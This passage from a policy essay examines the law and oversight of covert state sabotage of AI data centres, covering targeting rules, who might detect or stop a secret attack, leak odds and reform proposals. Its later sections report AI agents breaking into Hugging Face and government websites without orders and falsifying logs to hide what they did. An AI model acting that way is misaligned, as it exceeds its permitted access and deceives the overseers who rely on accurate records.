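Now suppose the same government burns down the data centre, or overheats it by taking over the cooling controls. The data centre also hosts patient records for hospitals and services for customers abroad. Either method is a use of force, even if it is carried out in secret, and may well be an armed attack too. France has said it would count a cyberattack as an armed attack if it caused substantial loss of life or significant physical or economic damage.

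The attack could also start an armed conflict, in which case the laws of war would apply. D'Ascanio asks in a teaching case whether Stuxnet did so, but does not answer. The laws of war clearly apply in an openly fought war, such as the one in which Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (2026), by Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt in Just Security, sets out the rules for when a data centre is a legitimate target.

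An attacker may target only a military objective, meaning a site that contributes effectively to military action and whose damage would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that currently runs or updates military AI would qualify, but not one that trained a military model in the past and no longer supports it. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told The Intercept that a site currently refining a model used in combat could be a target.

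The law excludes military advantages that are merely hypothetical. This is a serious obstacle to destroying a data centre to prevent superintelligence, because the attacker would be acting on what a future model might do. Planned military use can make a site a lawful target, but only if that use is almost certain. If the attacker is in doubt, it must presume that the building is civilian.

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The prevailing view is that military use makes the whole building a military objective, but an attack is still illegal if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt explain that the United States and Israel do not count damage to civilian parts of an indivisible building as civilian harm, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross does. Under both approaches, the attacker must consider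 foreseeable deaths among hospital patients, but not people losing access to their bank accounts unless that leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. The rule protects civilians regardless of nationality, so it should also cover patients abroad.

Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, take a stricter view. They argue that attacks on data centres are generally prohibited and that Iran's strikes were probably war crimes. A bomb cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building, and water supplies, transport and hospitals may depend on the civilian ones. They also warn that the American and Israeli bombing of at least two data centres in Tehran risked being unlawful for the same reasons.

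Klonowska and Schmitt thought a definite verdict was impossible without knowing how militaries used the Gulf sites. The public evidence better supports their caution, though they agree that the strikes were illegal if no military used the buildings. Moffet and Travers have the stronger point about services' hidden dependence on data centres. Outsiders rarely know which services a data centre supports, and one lawyer told The Intercept that even its operators may not know. The law requires an attacker to weigh only foreseeable harm, so an attacker who knows little about the building may have less to weigh. All four writers want armed forces to keep their data separate from civilian systems where they can.

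### What a victim may do

A state may not destroy machinery in another country, even with software, unless it has that country's consent, Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence. The law is unsettled on whether a state may corrupt a rival's data without physically damaging anything. This also makes it unclear how the victim may lawfully respond, because its options depend on which rule the saboteur broke.

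| The sabotage was | The victim may | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| An armed attack | Use force in self-defence | Force must be necessary and proportionate, and not mere retaliation |
| Unlawful, but not an armed attack | Take countermeasures, such as disrupting the attacker's own networks | Proportionate and, on the majority view, without force; normally only after asking the attacker to stop |
| Not unlawful | Impose sanctions or expel diplomats | The response must itself be lawful |

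A state that breaks a rule to protect an essential interest can also plead *necessity*, even if nobody has wronged it. But the danger must be grave and imminent, which Kurosaki thinks would be hard to show for a hidden flaw in an AI model.

A victim has to know who attacked it before it can respond with force or countermeasures. Schmitt thinks technically advanced states can identify attackers more easily than the public believes, but they may not want to reveal how. Late discovery can also limit the use of countermeasures, which are meant to stop a wrong or obtain reparation, not to punish. If a company discovers in 2028 that someone ruined its training run in 2026, there may be nothing left to stop. Its government could still demand compensation, but it would have to prove what the model would have been worth.

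## Who could hold a covert attack on an AI data centre to account

Legal rules can restrain a secret attack only if someone who knows about it is able to object. Suppose the spoiled training run described earlier was the work of an intelligence agency trying to slow a rival country's leading AI developer. The developer rents its chips from a cloud company, whose data centre also serves banks and hospitals in several countries. The attacking country's president approves the operation in January. The agency gets into the data centre in June, and from September its malware makes some chips return slightly wrong results. Training ends in November. In December the developer finds the new model disappointing and starts looking for errors in its own work.

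In the example, the attacking country has American-style oversight. A government without an independent legislature or press would face fewer checks at home but the same checks abroad.

| Possible check | When they would learn of the attack | Could they stop it? | Could they speak publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers | Before the approval in January | Yes, if the president accepts their advice | No |
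| Legislators | Before June if the attack needs a presidential finding; possibly only afterwards if the military carries it out | Not directly; they can object in private or try to cut the money | No |
| Allies | In the spring, if the agency needs their help | They could refuse to help | Yes, but they might expose their own part |
| The victim company | December at the earliest, and perhaps never | Only if it noticed during training | Yes, and it may have to |
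| Security researchers | After someone shares a copy of the malware | Probably too late | Yes |
| Officials who leak | From January | Only through the publicity they cause | Only by breaking the law |
| The rival state | When the company or its own spies find out | Yes, if training is still under way | Yes, but it may prefer silence |

Almost everyone who could learn of the attack before September works for a government, and most of them are not allowed to disclose it. The company and the researchers are free to, but they would probably find out only after the training run had ended.

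### Lawyers, legislators and allies

Government lawyers would hear of the plan early, and a president is unlikely to approve an attack that his lawyers call illegal. But the law on tampering that breaks nothing is unsettled, so the lawyers would have little basis for calling such an attack illegal. Nobody would argue the other side, and no court would review their opinion.

They could still ask which other customers use the same chips, and what would happen if the developer released the faulty model and a hospital relied on it. They could also apply a test from Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He advises governments against clandestine attacks on a serious rival unless they are confident that the attack is worthwhile and are ready for exposure or escalation. He also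 notes that an attack small enough to hide may not achieve much. The agency would therefore have to show that its tampering was both too subtle for the developer to recognise and large enough to matter.

If the president used limited notice, the eight congressional leaders would usually hear of the plan without their staff and would have to judge its technical side largely by themselves. The deadline for telling them is also debatable, because the start of the operation could be either the break-in in June or the first false result in September. A legislator told in June could press the president to call it off before it did any harm.

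The attackers at Natanz needed allies, including, according to Dutch press reports, an agent who could enter the plant. Attackers might need less help against a commercial data centre that is connected to the internet and runs on hardware anyone can buy, but a friendly country could be among the victims. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres outside China. An agency that wanted to spoil a Chinese training run might therefore have to break into a data centre in Singapore or Brazil. It would then have to ask that country's government for permission or attack a partner without warning.

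### The company and its customers

Natanz belonged to the Iranian state, which could hide its losses from almost everyone except international inspectors. The operator of a private data centre answers to investors, customers and regulators. A company listed in the United States must publicly report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors, although the attorney general can delay the report on national security grounds. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires cloud and data centre operators to warn the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident.

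These duties begin only when a company knows it has had an incident. A disappointing model does not count as one, so the developer in the example would have nothing to report in December. It would first have to suspect tampering and rule out more familiar explanations. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that recorded 18 major cloud outages between January and 10 November 2026, or about one every two and a half weeks. In May, lightning caused voltage fluctuations that disturbed the cooling at a Microsoft site, and rising temperatures forced shutdowns that lasted 22 hours. Sabotage of the cooling controls might have looked much the same.

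James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes the same difficulty for armed forces. When a complex system fails, its users may not know whether an adversary broke in or they made a mistake. He thinks this doubt could make peace slightly more likely, because commanders who distrust their own systems have more reason to avoid starting a conflict. A company cannot simply hold back, and would probably keep searching its own code.

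People can also see an attack where there is none. In mid-November 2026, faults hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, American air traffic control and a classified National Security Agency network within a few days of each other. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Homeland Security Secretary claimed "98% certainty" that the air traffic failure or the wider disruption was not a cyberattack, but a Republican senator doubted that it could be coincidence. Some people in the United States and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies. *Guardian* reporting, summarised in *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), found coincidental glitches and no coordinated attack. Yet IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* describes real intrusions that month at a hospital, a university and several software companies.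 A company that announced sabotage at such a time would need good evidence to be believed.

The cloud company's customers in other countries could provide some accountability. If the malware also corrupted a bank's calculations on the same chips, the bank could complain to its own regulator, which has no duty to keep the attacking government's secrets. But each customer would see only its own errors, and the cloud company, which could compare them, might lose business by admitting that someone had broken into its machines.

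### Fewer insiders, better analysis

AI hacking tools could reduce the number of people who have to know about an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters account that, during a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If an agency employed hundreds of human hackers for the same work, each of them would be a potential witness.

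A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each insider has a chance *p* of revealing the operation in any year, and that insiders act independently. The chance that *n* insiders keep the secret for *t* years is then:

chance of secrecy = (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each insider independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the operation in any given year. The chance that it stays secret for five years is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, with 200 insiders, and 0.999^100, or about 90 percent, with 20. A smaller group also contains fewer people who might object before the attack begins.

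Breaking in is only part of the work, however. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zetter that the expertise and human effort behind the simulation malware Fast16 were "massive". To spoil a training run without being noticed, the agency would have to know how the developer trains and checks its models. AI could speed up the analysis of stolen documents, but the agency might still have to recruit one of the developer's employees. If the agency used a commercial AI model, the company running it might also have records of the attack.

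AI also helps the defenders. The *Guardian* reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI are finding software flaws faster than companies can safely repair them. Each repair may close a saboteur's way in, but rushed repairs cause accidents, which make sabotage easier to hide. AI models also helped researchers understand Fast16 once they had a copy.

In the example, the hard part for researchers would be getting a copy of the malware. In November 2026 outsiders found malicious code in the web projects of 178 organisations, IBTimes UK reports, but that code ran on websites that anyone could inspect. Nobody outside the cloud company could inspect the machines that trained the model. AI therefore makes researchers more likely to understand malware once they have it, but helps them much less to obtain it. If AI also leaves fewer insiders to talk, the public will depend more on what the victim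 company records and is willing to share.

### Officials who leak

An official could reveal the attack while there was still time to stop it. The United States forbids such leaks but rarely prosecutes them. By 2013 it had ever brought fewer than a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers, according to the abstract of *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) by the law professor David Pozen. He thinks this is partly deliberate. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2013) quotes him as writing that powerful officials "share overlapping interests in maintaining a permissive culture of classified information disclosures".

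The political scientist Sagar (2013) disputes this explanation. He thinks presidents have been unable to stop leaks because they face legal and technological obstacles and because strong public feelings put pressure on elected leaders.

Pozen's explanation implies that senior officials who favour an operation will reveal it when publicity suits them, usually after the decision has been made. Sagar's implies that planners cannot rely on secrecy, but the public cannot rely on a timely leak either. Olympic Games offers some support to both. Part of the story leaked in January 2009, but the favourable account portraying the presidents as careful came out more than three years later.

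An official who objected to the attack could also complain lawfully to an inspector general or an intelligence committee. That would protect the official better than calling a reporter, but the people who received the complaint would also have to keep the matter secret.

### When silence prevents retaliation

Secrecy can also keep an attack from starting a war. The political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals sometimes cooperate in hiding military action from the public so that neither has to escalate. In the Korean War, for example, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots. Washington knew but kept quiet, partly because an angry public might have demanded a wider war.

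The rival government in the example could do the same. If it traced the attack in February, it could complain in private, help the developer to rebuild and avoid a public demand for revenge. It would also avoid admitting that it had failed to protect its leading AI company. But Iran controlled most of the information about Natanz, whereas a cloud company, foreign customers and their regulators would also have information about this attack. Disclosures that could be used to hold the attacker to account would also make it harder for the government to let the matter drop.

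This argument justifies silence toward the public better than silence toward legislators. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, point out that denials of covert action have become less believable, and that leaders have come to value the resulting ambiguity. They define covert action as interference that a state does not acknowledge, whether or not others know about it. An attacker that hoped to deter its rival, as the MAIM thesis suggests, would want the rival to guess who was responsible. The attacker's own legislators could then know less about the attack than the rival does. Briefing a few of them in secret would not force the rival to retaliate.

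Retaliation could fall on the attacker's own data centres. Mueller observes that a country behind in the AI race might accept damage to its own project in return for damage to the leader's more valuable one. The leader therefore has more to lose from an exchange of sabotage. Companies would bear much of that loss, though they would probably have had no say in the first attack. Retaliation could also be overt. Examples of overt attacks include Iran's strikes in the Gulf and a drone strike on a commercial data centre in the Russian city of Vladimir, reported in DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*.

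### Accidents and the US-China channel

Rival governments may also have to deal with AI systems that break into foreign computers without orders. Besides the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal, according to VOA. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents also entered several American government websites.

Suppose an agent of this kind, rather than an intelligence agency, had entered the data centre in June and altered the developer's files. Investigators would find foreign code, falsified logs and perhaps a trail to a company in the rival country. They could easily conclude that the rival government was behind the attack. A government that had ordered the sabotage could also blame a runaway agent.

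On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American and Chinese statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) each contain one sentence about it. The White House text did not specify how the channel would work, who would run it or which incidents would warrant using it, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

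The channel could be useful after an accident if the government responsible called first. A warning with technical records, sent before the other side had noticed anything, would be more convincing than an excuse offered after it had found out. The government could send that warning only if the company told it in time. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

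The channel would do less about deliberate sabotage. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as subjects of the talks, and neither covers an attack by a government. The agency in the example would have no reason to report itself. The victim's government could use the channel to ask for an explanation, and the attacker would have to admit the attack, refuse to answer or lie. If the lie came out, the other side would have less reason to believe the next report of a genuine accident.

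Bessent said on 10 November that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the channel's details were still unsettled, Veja reported. The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

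### Possible reforms

Congress could require the president to notify at least the eight leaders before any operation that would damage or corrupt civilian computing abroad, whichever agency carried it out. In the example, they would be notified before June even if the armed forces ran the operation. The notice could cover the likely effects on other customers and the plan for responding if the operation were exposed, so that the leaders could ask specific questions.

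The usual objection is that telling more people risks a leak. On the same illustrative figures as before, adding eight people to 200 insiders lowers the chance of keeping the secret for five years from about 37 to 35 percent. Adding them to 20 insiders lowers it from about 90 to 87 percent. Both drops are modest, though the second raises the risk of exposure by more than a third. Legislators may be more likely to talk than intelligence officers, which would make the drops larger. But outside scrutiny would also add more in the smaller operation, because fewer insiders could object. An exception for genuine emergencies, with notice within 48 hours, would address the complaint that consultation takes too long.

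The president's approval could expire after, say, six months unless he renewed it in writing. Approval given in January would expire in July, after the break-in but before the tampering, and the agency would have to explain what it had learned about the data centre's other customers. Officials might treat renewal as a formality, especially if only the operation's managers attended the meeting, as accounts of the 2010 Stuxnet discussion suggest. Requiring evidence from outside the agency would make it harder to treat renewal that way.

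The attacker could also build an expiry date into the malware, much as an early version of Stuxnet was set to stop spreading. That would limit the attack on the chips, but the faulty model would stay faulty and the developer could go on selling it.

**Independent damage review.** Engineers and lawyers who have security clearances but no part in the operation could check its effects during and after the attack. Unlike the officials who briefed Obama on Stuxnet in 2010, they would have little reason to exaggerate its success.

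The reviewers would also struggle to get evidence, because they would depend on the agency's own spying, public outage reports and the developer's published results. Their most useful task might be to track who uses the faulty model. If a hospital began to use it, the attacking government could be the only party that knew it was unsafe. Warning the hospital might expose the operation, while staying silent might lead to deaths. A rule written in advance that gave priority to the warning would keep the agency from making that choice alone.

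The government could be required to publish the approval, the legal opinion and the damage review after ten years, unless the sitting president gave written reasons for a further delay. Officials who expected to see their names in print might take more care, and historians would no longer depend on whichever participants chose to talk. The reviewers would have to remove anything that could identify a spy.

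Publication after ten years would come too late to help the developer or a patient harmed by its model. It could also revive the dispute with the rival state, and some allies who expected to be named might refuse to take part. The government could sooner publish its legal reasoning, without identifying the target, and the number of attacks on civilian computing approved each year. Voters and other governments could then debate whether such attacks were acceptable without learning which data centre the agency had entered.
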